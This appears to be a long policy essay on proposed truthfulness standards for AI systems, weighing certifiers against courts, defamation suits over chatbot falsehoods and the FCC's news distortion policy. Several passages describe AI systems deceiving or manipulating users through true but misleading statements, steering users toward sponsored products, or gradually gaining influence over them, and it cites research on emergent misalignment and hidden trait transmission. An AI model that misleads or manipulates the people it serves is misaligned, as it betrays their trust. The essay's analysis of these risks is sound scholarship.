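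Collman gives a reason to doubt part of the market argument. He is not very worried about people trusting AI too little, because a company or society that refused to use reliable systems would be at a serious disadvantage and have a strong incentive to start using them. Misplaced trust can last much longer. An AI system that steals from its users will soon lose them, but one that makes them richer while gradually gaining influence over what they do with the money may keep them indefinitely. If he is right, markets will eventually correct excessive distrust, but misplaced trust is the more serious problem, and an unreliable certificate could make it worse.

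Even if markets supply too little truthfulness, that alone doesn't justify appointing a judge who can impose penalties. Governments fund weather forecasts without fining inaccurate forecasters. They could likewise fund tests of AI systems and publish the results, which would give customers and developers much of the information they lack. Penalties are more useful when a company knowingly profits from its system's false statements, because publishing a test score may not change its behaviour.

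### Questions that nobody is fighting over

Evans and colleagues pointed out in discussion of the paper that people ask AI systems about more than the elections and pandemics that critics of truth bodies talk about. Many questions have little to do with politics, such as those about engineering or a particular doctor's expertise. AI systems in 2021 got many of these wrong, so a standard could do a lot of good without touching anything political, although the authors accepted that it would eventually need some way of handling controversy.

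The benefits Evans and colleagues hope for are also fairly unpolitical. People who could rely on AI statements might use an AI system as a trusted third party to broker a deal or detect fraud. Scientists could build on what an AI system told them as they build on each other's work. When one reader complained about the record of fact-checkers, Evans and colleagues replied that a few notorious mistakes prove little, since any institution will make some. They would rather know how often the institution is right across all its statements, including the easy ones, and whether any alternative does better.

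This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a truth standard must be mainly about politics, but it fits badly with the argument about markets. Customers often find out when an assistant gives them bad engineering advice, and they complain or switch to another one. Evans himself told Kokotajlo that developers would have reason to make systems fairly truthful on uncontroversial topics and, on controversial ones, to keep them close to what the audience already believed. If so, customers may not need an official judge much on uncontroversial questions, where it is safest, and the market does worst on controversial questions, where the judge is most dangerous.

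The hat shop is an exception. How much ultraviolet light a hat blocks is not a political question, but the shop gains from exaggerating and the shopper cannot easily check. The same is true of the condition of a used car or the fees on a savings account. The case for standards is strongest in situations like these, because the market may well fail and a judge has little opportunity to police opinion. But it supports something closer to consumer protection than to a general standard for everything AI systems assert.

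### From standards to tools

Two of the paper's best-known authors have since moved on to other work. Evans now does technical research rather than work on the design of institutions. He directs a research group in Berkeley that is also called Truthful AI, and according to MATS's profile *Owain Evans*, he is investigating dangerous capabilities and the emergence of misalignment (roughly, goals or behaviour that developers did not want) in language models.

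Some of the work listed on Evans's page, *Owain Evans*, helps the critics, however. *Emergent Misalignment* describes how training a model for one narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly, and *Subliminal Learning* describes how models can pass on traits through hidden signals in data. Neither paper is about truth judges, but both make it harder to dismiss the fear that a biased certifier's slant would spread beyond the subjects it tested, or pass unnoticed from one AI system to another.

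Cotton-Barratt has stayed closer to the original subject. The page *Owen Cotton-Barratt* on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, lists nine articles that he wrote with colleagues there, dated March 2025 to April 2026. Several are about AI tools that help people reason and coordinate, and none has standards or regulation in its title.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), by Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut, describes five tools for working out what to trust. One would extend the community notes used on the social network X to the whole internet. A note correcting a doubtful claim would appear only if a large consensus of readers was likely to find it helpful. Another tool would flag misleading rhetoric as people read or write, and a third would trace a claim back to its sources. A fourth would score public figures on whether their factual claims matched primary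 sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. On controversial subjects, its users could choose which sources to trust, or the tool could mark the subject as controversial.

The remaining tool, a set of public tests for AI systems, comes closest to the 2021 proposal. The tests would cover such things as bias, flattery and manipulation. To look for bias, a tester might change only the company or ideology attached to a position and see whether the system's answer changed. The tests would also support a "pedantic mode", which users could turn on to have an AI system avoid any statement that was false or could be read as false. This mode is stricter than the rule against negligent falsehoods, but it applies only to people who ask for it.

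The tests serve some of the same purposes as a certifier, but they would influence developers through published leaderboards. Journalists and other interested people would read the leaderboards, and developers would improve their systems to attract users or to score well. Forethought expects that most people will never look at the rankings, but the tests could still help because developers tend to improve what they can measure. None of the five tools depends on a regulator that can punish a developer for a false statement.

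Cotton-Barratt's recent work has turned from standards with sanctions to tools that people choose to use. The 2021 paper already allowed for voluntary standards, so this is not a retraction, and the aim has hardly changed. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* expresses the hope that easier ways of tracking what is trustworthy could produce "an equilibrium which rewards honesty". This is much the same escape from a bad equilibrium as in the comparison with corruption, except that it would rely on better-informed users instead of the law.

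Voluntary tools avoid the most obvious form of the objection, because nobody has to use them, but they do not avoid all of it. When Evans and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that people could opt in to standards and choose among competing evaluators, a commenter replied that individual choice might be enough to split the internet between the major ideologies, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Most people do not entirely agree with any of these ideologies, and would have to put up with some censorship and propaganda.

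The tools may also become cheap for everyone, including propagandists. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden predict that, as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly. A government or political party could do this as easily as a charity.

People may also become less free to refuse the tools. Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, a podcast with Cotton-Barratt and his colleague Rose Hadshar, discusses a move from individual tools to "background infrastructure" for society's decisions. A reader can easily remove a browser extension she dislikes. If every browser came with the same notes and reliability scores, most readers would probably leave them on, and whoever controlled the scoring would have much of the influence that critics feared an official judge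 would have.

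## The view that courts already judge falsehood

One reply to the Ministry of Truth objection is that it would also condemn the courts, because every country already has officials who rule on what is true. A judge can find that a salesman lied about a used car, that a witness lied under oath, or that a newspaper's story about a surgeon was false. Evans and colleagues begin from the laws against fraud, perjury and defamation (false statements that damage someone's reputation). The judges who apply these laws make mistakes, use discretion, face pressure from interested people and follow precedent. Those are the first four steps of the argument that a judge of AI truth ends up policing opinion, yet few people would compare a libel court in Chicago to Orwell's ministry.

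If the argument worked as it stands, it would apply to that court too. Critics of an AI standard therefore need to explain how courts differ. A good answer is that courts rule on falsehood only under fairly tight conditions.

### The limits on courts

A court usually judges a falsehood only when a particular person says it injured them. That person must prove harm, and often something about what the speaker knew or intended. The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the loser can appeal. Although Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez* invoked Orwell, it left the laws against fraud, perjury and defamation standing.

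Few laws have all of these limits. The details vary between countries, but roughly:

| | Who can bring a case | Harm | Speaker's state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil fraud | The person deceived | A loss from relying on the falsehood | Knew it was false, or did not care |
| Perjury | A prosecutor | None, but the lie must matter to the proceedings | Did not believe the statement |
| Defamation | The person the statement is about | Damage to reputation, which some courts presume | In the United States, usually at least negligence |
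| False advertising | A regulator, sometimes a customer or rival | A likely effect on what people buy | Usually irrelevant |
| *Truthful AI* standard | Left open; a certifier needs no complaint | None | Irrelevant |

American libel law shows what can happen when the limits are weak. In 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that got some details wrong about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued, although the advertisement did not name him. The jury, which Alabama law allowed to presume harm and malice, awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1964. It held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Later decisions extended the rule to public figures.

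So courts have not always stayed out of politics, and people who make the "proves too much" reply should admit it. Officials in Alabama used an ordinary law about false statements against a political movement, and the statements were partly false. But the case also supports the reply, because the Supreme Court corrected the outcome on appeal. It did so by adopting a stricter test of the speaker's state of mind, which is one of the limits that the *Truthful AI* standard leaves out.

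### Why the standard needs neither harm nor intent

Evans and colleagues considered and rejected a rule against damaging falsehoods. An evaluator would have to find out whether damage had occurred, which they call "difficult and expensive to judge" because it means tracing events well beyond the statement. Such a rule would also miss people who suffered only indirectly or never realised they had been deceived. If the hat shop's claim about ultraviolet light led a thousand customers to stay in the sun too long, one of them might get skin cancer twenty years later, but she could hardly prove that the hat caused it.

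They left out intent because it is unclear what the word means for an AI system. Both choices are provisional. They say later, more complex standards might consider whether a falsehood was motivated or caused harm.

A rule that doesn't require harm doesn't require an injured person either, so a third limit largely disappears with the first two. The burden of proof also changes. An American who sues for libel usually loses if she can't show that the statement was false, whereas an AI system could fail the standard by being too confident about something that is probably true. The proposal does not rule out appeals.

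The critic answers that the requirements to prove harm and intent keep courts from judging opinions. An opinion about the minimum wage rarely injures anyone in a way they could prove, and the people who voice it usually believe it. A judge with strong views on economics therefore has few chances to impose them. The cost of proving harm, which Evans and colleagues count as a drawback, also discourages people from suing over every statement they dislike.

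The critic's argument about harm seems stronger than the one about intent. An intent requirement mainly protects people who are sincerely mistaken, and an AI system may have no sincere convictions to protect. The negligence test already excuses its developer for unavoidable errors. A harm requirement, by contrast, keeps whole subjects out of court no matter who is speaking.

Under false advertising law, regulators can often act without proving intent or an actual loss, but they mostly avoid judging opinions because the law covers only what sellers say about their goods. One American state attorney general has, however, invoked such a law over chatbots' opinions of presidents. A truth standard with a similarly narrow subject could probably do without proof of harm. A standard for everything that AI systems assert would lack both the narrow subject and the requirement to prove harm.

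### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) of the Oxford Internet Institute searched European law for such a duty and found specific duties but no general one. Advertisers must describe their goods accurately, and many countries require archives to keep accurate records. The European Union's charter of rights protects even incorrect statements, and a duty to be truthful arises only when someone's speech infringes another person's rights. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to be free of fake news. It sees its role as letting competing views be heard and, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial, declines to settle disputes about historical truth.

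European courts judge falsehood in particular kinds of dispute, but at least one of the most important has declined to judge it in general, which is good evidence for the critic.

Wachter and her colleagues conclude instead that the law leaves a gap. They are concerned with careless speech, their term for answers to factual questions that a model presents as authoritative but that contain errors or invented references, rely on a single school of thought, omit vital context, or give no sign of uncertainty. They think the law already deals with acute harms such as libel, whereas careless speech gradually misinforms people and erodes the knowledge they share. It is hard to sue over that gradual harm because a claimant would have to prove fault, causation and damage. Evans and colleagues left harm out of their standard for much the same reason.

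One of the dangers on their list resembles Winston Smith's job of rewriting records of the past, except that no official would have ordered it. Language models tend to repeat whichever account of the past is most common in their training data, so minority accounts may gradually disappear. Companies also train models to avoid offensive subjects, and a model that refuses to discuss a genocide helps to erase the memory of it.

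Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech. It would apply to companies that provide general or specialised language models, and to commercial products built on them. The companies would have to bring their models closer to the truth and draw on plural, representative sources. They would report to public institutions and civil society on how they did this, consult local people about especially contentious topics, and involve the public in retraining and in setting limits on what models say. The researchers insist that no public or private body should be "the sole arbiter of truth", and they do not want models to follow a single authoritative body of knowledge. They also object that AI companies already make these decisions in private.

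Dividing the work among so many people should make it harder for anyone to impose a party line, but it does not settle who decides whether a company has broken the duty. Wachter and colleagues think liability law is the most promising route, which suggests that a court would decide. The court would have to judge which views were relevant and whether the answer represented them fairly. The duty is also deliberately broad, and in one respect it goes further than the standard in *Truthful AI*, because an entirely accurate answer can still breach it by leaving something out.

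### A doctor's licence and the minimum wage

A chatbot might falsely tell a patient that a named doctor has lost her licence, and later tell another user, just as flatly, that a minimum wage causes no job losses.

The doctor can sue for defamation. In Delaware, she would have to show that the statement was defamatory, referred to her, reached someone else who understood its defamatory character, and injured her (Adams, 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The medical register would settle whether it was false. Courts have traditionally presumed some injury when a false statement concerns a person's fitness for their profession, so she might not have to prove that she lost money. She could still lose if the patient never believed the chatbot, or if the court decided that the developer had taken reasonable care.

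Under the *Truthful AI* standard, an adjudicator would also look at the register and then decide whether the claim was negligent. The claim would be hard to excuse if the system could have consulted the register or said that it didn't know. It would not matter whether the patient believed the claim. A certifier might catch the problem before any patient saw it. The process looks quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit and does not police anyone's opinions, though the penalty would not necessarily compensate the doctor.

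Nobody can sue for defamation over a general claim about the minimum wage. Under Georgia law, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, readers must reasonably be able to take the statement as describing "actual facts about the plaintiff" or events the plaintiff took part in. A general claim about the minimum wage does neither, so the judge never has to decide whether it is true.

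An adjudicator under the *Truthful AI* standard would have to decide how mixed the evidence is before failing the claim "costs no jobs" for overconfidence. The duty Wachter and colleagues propose would lead to a similar inquiry, since the chatbot gave no sign of uncertainty and mentioned only one side. A company might satisfy that duty by showing that its system usually reports both sides, but somebody would still have to approve its account of what those sides are.

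Dropping the requirement of harm helps the doctor, but it also has the evaluator judging claims about economics. A rule limited to checkable statements about named people would keep most of the benefit to the doctor and leave the evaluator few economic claims to judge.

### What courts have done with AI falsehoods

People and companies filed at least six defamation cases over AI output in American courts in the two years to November 2025, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* adds that most such cases were dismissed or quietly settled, often before a court had ruled on anything substantial.

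In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled against the radio host Mark Walters in his defamation suit, *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it falsely told him that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, gives three separate reasons for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

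Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI was at fault because a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to the ABA Journal, the judge answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. She also cited an expert's opinion that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. An adjudicator under the *Truthful AI* standard would instead look at ChatGPT's particular statement, and ChatGPT could presumably have said that it had not read the lawsuit. The warnings might have counted in its favour, but OpenAI's general efforts would not have excused the statement.

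Tedone thinks the result is hard to dispute on those facts, but doubts that disclaimers will matter as much once people routinely trust AI systems. She also thinks a similar claim would be hard to win in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to reputation. No British court had ruled on AI libel by November 2025, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025).

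Later claimants have had stronger facts. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The summaries contained a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to the state courts in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

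In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's chatbots invented sexual assault accusations, a criminal record and an ex-wife for him. Google did not contend that the 22 statements he listed were true. It argued that he had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Adams found his allegations sufficient at this stage and did not decide the new questions about AI. His allegations include a claim that Google deliberately biased its AI against people its executives disagreed with, which he says he learned from the AI. Adams called this theory sensational but would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

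Starbuck's suit against Google is about as political as a libel case gets. The usual limits on libel claims still let the court decide it without ruling on whether his campaigns against corporate diversity programmes are right. The court has to decide questions such as whether Google knew that its statements about him were false.

They also make the process slow. Starbuck first complained to Google in December 2023. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says he complained in May 2025 after AI Overviews displayed a claim that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his suit go ahead. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that other false claims about him were still appearing late that month. The best practical argument for having a certifier or adjudicator is that one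 might have acted much sooner.

In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews that linked two publishers to scams. Google had argued that users could check the results for themselves. The court held that the Overviews were Google's own statements, partly because they made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). It also gave little weight to free speech, reasoning that an AI's opinion is the result of an algorithm and does not express anyone's conviction. Google said it would appeal, as Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling*.

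The Munich ruling fits the view that courts can handle AI falsehoods under existing law, because it protected two identifiable businesses from specific false claims. But no company can guarantee that every AI answer is correct. Techdirt suggests that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany if the ruling stands, and that some chatbot companies might leave any country that adopts the same rule. People could therefore have fewer AI systems to use even if courts rule only on factual claims and never on opinions.

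## Whether a narrow rule stays narrow

Evans and colleagues propose a rule without the requirements of harm and intent that restrain courts, and they rely on other limits instead. The rule would cover only what a system states, deal first with the most severe falsehoods, never force a system to speak, and permit almost any opinion that came with a suitable caveat. An evaluation body that kept to these limits would have little chance to police opinion, but critics doubt that it would keep to them.

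### What the rule leaves alone

The hat shop's assistant breaks the rule if it says a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light. It can still praise the hat's colour, change the subject when a shopper asks about sunburn, or mention only the expensive hats.

Caveats matter most on controversial subjects. Evans and colleagues would accept an answer saying that the minimum wage does not seem to reduce employment much in most places, but that "there are many people who disagree with my interpretation of the evidence". They treat views that hardly anyone holds in a similar way. A system that says without qualification that the Earth is flat has stated a negligent falsehood, but it could put forward the same view if it made clear that nearly all experts reject it.

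Severity here means how clearly false a statement is, regardless of the damage it does. The authors left out of the paper a draft scoring method that raises the falsity of each statement to the fourth power. Without the exponent, four statements that are each 25% false would add up to 1, the same score as one outright falsehood. With it, they add up to 4 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.016, so the outright falsehood counts 64 times as much as the four combined. The author who described the method called the exponent of four a best guess. An evaluator who used a method like this would spend little effort on debatable claims, which could narrow the rule in practice.

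One proposed warning sign is an opinion that AI systems cannot express, whatever caveats they attach. Anyone can look for this by asking several systems to state an unpopular view with every possible qualification. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because the rule lets systems stay silent. The developer may fear the evaluator, or may just want to avoid bad publicity. To tell which, a critic would need to see the evaluator's verdicts on the subject, and there may be none if every developer avoids it.

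### Disagreement about what is controversial

One reader of the paper objected online that people often disagree about whether a question is controversial. Partisans may regard the other side's view as bad faith or hate speech, and adding a caveat would not make it acceptable to them.

Suppose an evaluator is convinced that economists have settled the minimum wage question. If a system's statement notes that many people disagree, she will see false balance, as most of us would if it said that many people doubt that smoking causes cancer. She might fail the statement despite the caveat and sincerely believe that she was applying the rule.

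The reader also complained about the record of fact-checkers. One author responded mainly to that complaint, proposing more precise ways to work out what an ambiguous statement means. Those methods would not help an evaluator decide which disputes are real.

The flat-Earth example contains a better answer. The rule lets a system take the unpopular side even of a settled question, as long as the system is frank about how unpopular that side is. An evaluator who followed this literally could pass the caveated claim about the minimum wage without deciding whether the subject was controversial, although she would still have to check that the caveat described expert opinion fairly. The partisan evaluator would therefore be breaking the rule, not merely interpreting it as the objection supposes. The wording does not stop her, but other people could more easily point out the violation.

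In his critique, *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, Collman argues that a caveat can itself mislead. If a system that plainly knows a subject well says that it has "no idea" about some claim, listeners will conclude that the matter is less certain than it looks, and they will be misled if the system has good reason to think the claim true. If the system is right 80% of the time when it professes very low confidence, listeners will learn to interpret those words as meaning 80%. Some may even read its answers through software that removes the caveats.

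Collman therefore rejects the paper's assumption that a less confident statement is always less likely to count as a negligent falsehood. If he is right, an evaluator who wanted to prevent all deception would have to penalise excessive doubt as well as excessive confidence, and developers would have no reliably safe way to phrase an unpopular view. The evaluator could instead keep cautious phrasing safe by tolerating some statements that mislead through excessive doubt. The resulting deception would not be trivial, since tobacco companies spent decades defending cigarettes largely by professing doubt, but anyone who fears a Ministry of Truth should probably accept that risk.

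### Misleading people without stating a falsehood

Collman mainly argues that a rule against explicit falsehoods will move manipulation elsewhere, which he calls displaced harm. A system that still gains by misleading people will use any methods it still has. Removing 95% of its methods may achieve little if it then uses the other 5% more often. He compares this to training a chess program never to give checkmate with its queen. The program would still beat an ordinary player every time, using different moves.

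The assistant in the hat shop could use some of those moves. Suppose a shopper believes that UVB is the only ultraviolet light that can hurt her. The assistant knows she believes this and says, truthfully, that the hat blocks UVB. She leaves believing that the hat will protect her completely, though the assistant has said nothing false. Several systems could also each make an acceptable statement that contributes to a false impression, so that an adjudicator who checked each statement separately would find no system at fault. Or a system could influence beliefs through fiction, since novels change what readers think is likely or important even though readers do not take them as sets of factual claims.

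The harm might even grow, because crude lies make people suspicious, whereas people who know that a system is certified may relax just when it has switched to subtler methods. Collman says he has shown only that this is possible. He adds that users might instead become more wary if a system never lies but is noticeably manipulative, since they could learn from it that AI systems mislead people when they have the incentive and the opportunity. He doubts that most users would learn this.

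The e-book experiment described earlier partly supports Collman's argument, because its sales agent steered most users towards sponsored titles and few of them noticed. But it did not compare an agent that was allowed to lie with one that was not, so it does not show how much manipulation would shift from lying to other methods under a ban on falsehoods. The chess comparison also assumes an opponent so strong that losing a piece hardly matters. For a weaker system, lying may be by far the easiest way to manipulate people, in which case a ban would do more good. Collman accepts that standards would be useful in some sense for systems that cannot yet manipulate people in ways that are hard to detect, but fewer systems will fit that description as they improve.

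Collman finds a related problem in tying penalties to how clearly false a statement is. A claim that the United States has three billion people is more clearly false than a claim that it has 370 million, but it will fool fewer people. Suppose a developer can halve the probability of a large, obvious error only by doubling the probability of a small, subtle one. Suppose too that both errors cause the same expected harm when they happen, but the large one carries four times the penalty. If each starts with probability *p*, the change lowers the expected penalty by 20%, from 4*p* + *p* = 5*p* to 2*p* + 2*p* = 4*p*. But it raises the expected number of errors, and so the harm, by 25%, from 2*p* to 2.5*p*. Collman admits that this exact situation is unlikely, but he seems right that a body that ignores harm may reward developers for the wrong improvements.

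These gaps would create pressure to widen the rule. After a scandal in which a certified system ruined people with carefully chosen true statements, a regulator would find it hard to explain that the system had complied with the standard.

But a ban on misleading people would give the regulator far more discretion. Collman imagines a system that describes a man called Steve as the kind of guy who would wear slippers to a baseball game. Whether Steve would really do this hardly matters. The listener forms a dozen impressions of him, some more accurate than before and some less, and an evaluator would have to decide which ones count. Someone who claims to know what matters to every listener comes close to claiming to know what *should* matter to them. He thinks that having evaluators rule out misleading statements one by one would feel like "top-down enforcement of right-think".

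A narrow rule may fail to protect people from manipulation, and a rule broad enough to protect them may become the "Ministry of Truth" that critics fear. This is the most serious difficulty for the claim that the rule would stay narrow, but the body that judges truth need not also handle manipulation. A ban like the one on subliminal techniques in the draft European AI Act could address some of it. A rule can also cover more kinds of deception without covering more subjects. American advertising law, for example, has long covered misleading impressions as well as false statements without spreading beyond selling. Extending a rule to more subjects is much more dangerous to free opinion than extending it to more kinds of deception.

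### Asking the system about its own statements

Evans and colleagues hope to catch statements that are true but misleading without widening the rule. In their technique, truthfulness amplification, the shopper asks the assistant whether a third party would call its earlier statements misleading. A rule about explicit claims could then catch some deception that is only implied.

The assistant may still decline to answer. A sensible shopper would take that as a bad sign, unless the assistant declined all such questions, in which case she would learn nothing from the refusal. The technique therefore works only if assistants have to answer such questions, or if customers avoid assistants that won't.

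Users also have to think of asking. Collman argues that the systems best able to mislead a person are those that know her well, and that they can save their deceptions for moments when she is unlikely to check. A system that knows little about her cannot time its deceptions this way, but a standard could hardly require it to avoid misleading her, since it cannot know what would. He is more optimistic about specialists using the technique during certification, when they can question a system at length on everybody's behalf. After deployment, a few users who ask might be enough if the penalties were high.

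Letting users ask a system whether its answer was misleading can also require the adjudicator to judge whether a political argument was balanced. Suppose a system lists four true facts about the minimum wage, all favourable to it, and a user asks whether a fair-minded third party would find the list misleading. The system says no, and the user complains. To decide whether that "no" was a negligent falsehood, the adjudicator must form a view of what a fair-minded person would think of the selection of evidence, even though the rule still formally covers only explicit claims. This would be harmless for an uncontroversial topic such as hats, but for politics it might be wiser to let users ask the question and exclude the answers from adjudication, though this would make the answers less reliable.

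### A standard that is meant to rise

Evans and colleagues hope that minimum requirements will rise as AI systems become better at recognising falsehoods. The definition of negligence also depends on what an AI system of the time could feasibly have known, so a statement that is excusable one year could be negligent a few years later without any change to the wording of the rule.

Raising the standard over time is an advantage in most subjects. As chemistry assistants improve, customers should be able to expect fewer mistakes. But a higher standard also allows fewer unqualified claims where the evidence is mixed. Suppose evaluators at first tolerate a 20% risk that a confident claim is false, and later only 2%. Many claims about economics or history that once passed will then need caveats. Evaluators will have to make fine judgments about probability to decide which ones, and those are the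 judgments a biased evaluator can most easily skew.

Pursuing some of the benefits described in the paper would also draw the standard into politics. Evans and colleagues hope that reliable AI systems could improve public understanding and democratic decisions. Accurate answers about a candidate's record or the size of the budget deficit give voters some of that benefit. But voters also want to know whether a policy worked, and a system that declines every such question or responds with a list of caveats will not help them much. Supporters who promise better voting will therefore have a reason to push evaluators towards the questions that the caveats were meant to help them avoid.

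In reply, the paper proposes rules that would prevent egregious untruths without making systems conform, and it would encourage systems to propose alternative theories. It also considers tiered standards, with a modest requirement and a demanding one, so that a developer could meet the higher standard without every developer having to.

These replies reduce the danger most when the demanding tier is voluntary. A mandatory standard that rises automatically is harder to defend, because nobody has to vote for the increase. A legislature could partly address this by listing the permitted subjects in the law and requiring a new vote to add any. Evaluators would still be free to demand more accuracy on the listed subjects.

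### The American rule against news distortion

The United States has had a very narrow official rule about false news for more than half a century. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, developed its news distortion policy in a series of decisions starting in 1969. The policy covers only over-the-air stations, not newspapers, websites or cable channels.

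The FCC's news distortion policy is narrower than the *Truthful AI* standard in nearly every respect. A complainant must show that a station distorted the news deliberately, not through honest error or carelessness. The distortion must concern a significant event, not an incidental detail. The complainant also needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as an instruction from management to slant a story or proof of a bribe. Opinions are exempt, and a separate law forbids the commission from censoring broadcasters.

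An early case concerned *Hunger in America*, a CBS documentary that showed a dying baby and attributed its death to malnutrition. Critics said the baby had died because it was born prematurely. The commission declined to punish CBS, saying that no government agency can authenticate the news or should try to. It mostly kept to this position. In the policy's first fifty years, it found against broadcasters about a dozen times at most, usually with mild consequences.

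In October 2024 a conservative legal group complained to the FCC that CBS had distorted an interview with Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, by broadcasting different parts of one answer on two programmes. The FCC's outgoing chair dismissed the complaint in January 2025, along with complaints about ABC and NBC stations and a challenge to a Fox station's licence over false claims about the 2020 election. Within days, the new chair, Brendan Carr, revived the CBS, ABC and NBC complaints but left the Fox challenge dismissed. The commission obtained the full transcript from CBS and published it. The transcript showed that CBS had aired two parts of the same answer, which is ordinary editing, but the complaint stayed open.

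CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed the commission's approval for a merger at the time, and Carr had said the complaint was likely to come up in the review. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit about the interview. The commission had not found that CBS distorted anything when it approved the merger later that month, after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias.

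Carr also applied the phrase "news distortion" to things that were hardly news reports. In September 2025, after the comedian Jimmy Kimmel commented on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in a monologue, Carr suggested that stations carrying such material could be fined or lose their licences for a pattern of news distortion. ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days. That November, former FCC chairs and commissioners from both parties asked the commission to abolish the policy, and Carr refused. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, he warned broadcasters to correct "news distortions" before their licences came up for renewal.

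The policy's wording did not change. A finding still required deliberate intent and outside evidence, but Carr did not need a finding, because an open complaint put enough pressure on a company that wanted something else from the commission. This counts against the idea that a tight definition, even after decades of restraint, will keep a truth rule narrow. The *Truthful AI* standard, which requires neither intent nor outside evidence, would give a hostile official more grounds for action.

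This is only one case, and critics choose it because it went badly, so it doesn't show how often narrow rules grow. Some, such as the false advertising laws, have stayed about as narrow as legislators made them. It is also hard to say how much the policy itself contributed. Carr had power over licences and mergers, and he pressured broadcasters over other matters, such as their diversity programmes, without mentioning distortion. A certifier that could only withhold a certificate would have much less to threaten with than a regulator that also decided which AI systems could be released.

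The case suggests that people who design a truth standard should worry about investigations at least as much as definitions. They could require evidence of a violation before an evaluator may demand internal records. They could also set a deadline for the evaluator to rule or drop the complaint, since CBS had no verdict to appeal while its merger was pending.

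## Whether evidence can decide what counts as false

Even if a legislature limits a truth standard to a short list of subjects and nobody abuses the power to investigate, evaluators still have to decide which statements on those subjects are false. Critics expect opinion to enter here, because someone has to use judgement to get from the evidence to a verdict. Evans and colleagues hope that a careful procedure, which they call the ground-truth process, can limit how much judgement is needed.

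### From a sentence to a score

Evaluators first have to work out what the AI system claimed. They split a long answer into separate claims and judge each one in light of what came before it. A forecast of rain in New York and a dry day in San Francisco contains two claims, and the system may be right about only one.

Some claims have more than one reading. Mount Everest is the tallest mountain but does not have the largest volume, so whether it is the "biggest" depends on what the speaker meant. Evans and colleagues would keep both readings and weight each by how likely listeners are to take the statement that way. To set the weights, they suggest asking listeners how likely the system would be, if asked to clarify, to say it had meant each reading, and then averaging the answers. Because the weights depend on what listeners expect, a system cannot change them by insisting afterwards that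 it meant the harmless reading.

Evaluators then give each reading an accuracy score from 0 to 1. For a clear claim, the score is the probability that it is true. For a vague one, such as a promise that something will happen around 2pm, the score is a looser measure of how close the claim came to the truth. Evaluators multiply each score by the reading's weight and add the results to score the whole statement.

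A low score shows only that the statement was probably false. To establish negligence, evaluators also need to show that an AI system could have known this. They could compare the statement with what similar systems say, as in the hat example, but that fails if every shopping assistant gains from the same exaggeration. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest training a varied group of AI systems to predict the evaluators' scores, limiting the resources those systems can use so that the comparison is fair, and treating their combined prediction as a benchmark. A statement is a negligent falsehood if the evaluators' score and the benchmark both fall below a set threshold.

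They make an exception for probabilities. Suppose a system gives a 25% chance of rain, the evaluators think 10% was right, and the benchmark systems give 40%. The system came closer to the evaluators' figure than the benchmark systems did, so it was not negligent, even though the evaluators disagree with it.

The benchmark protects developers from being judged in hindsight but does little to protect them from biased evaluators. Its systems learn from the evaluators' scores, so if the evaluators consistently favour one side of a dispute, the benchmark will probably favour it too. An outsider might then mistake the benchmark's agreement with the evaluators for independent confirmation.

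### How the weights can decide the verdict

Suppose an AI system says "There were no guns at the protest", and police say they found guns on three people in a crowd of thousands. Read strictly, the statement scores 0.05, which allows for a small chance that the police are wrong. Read loosely, to mean that hardly anyone had a gun, it scores 0.9. Two evaluators accept both scores but disagree about how listeners would take the sentence. One gives the strict reading a weight of 0.8, for an overall score of 0.22 (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9). The other gives it a weight of 0.2, for a score of 0.73 (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9). If the threshold is 0.5 and the benchmark matches the judgment of whichever evaluator is in charge, the statement fails under the first evaluator and passes under the second.

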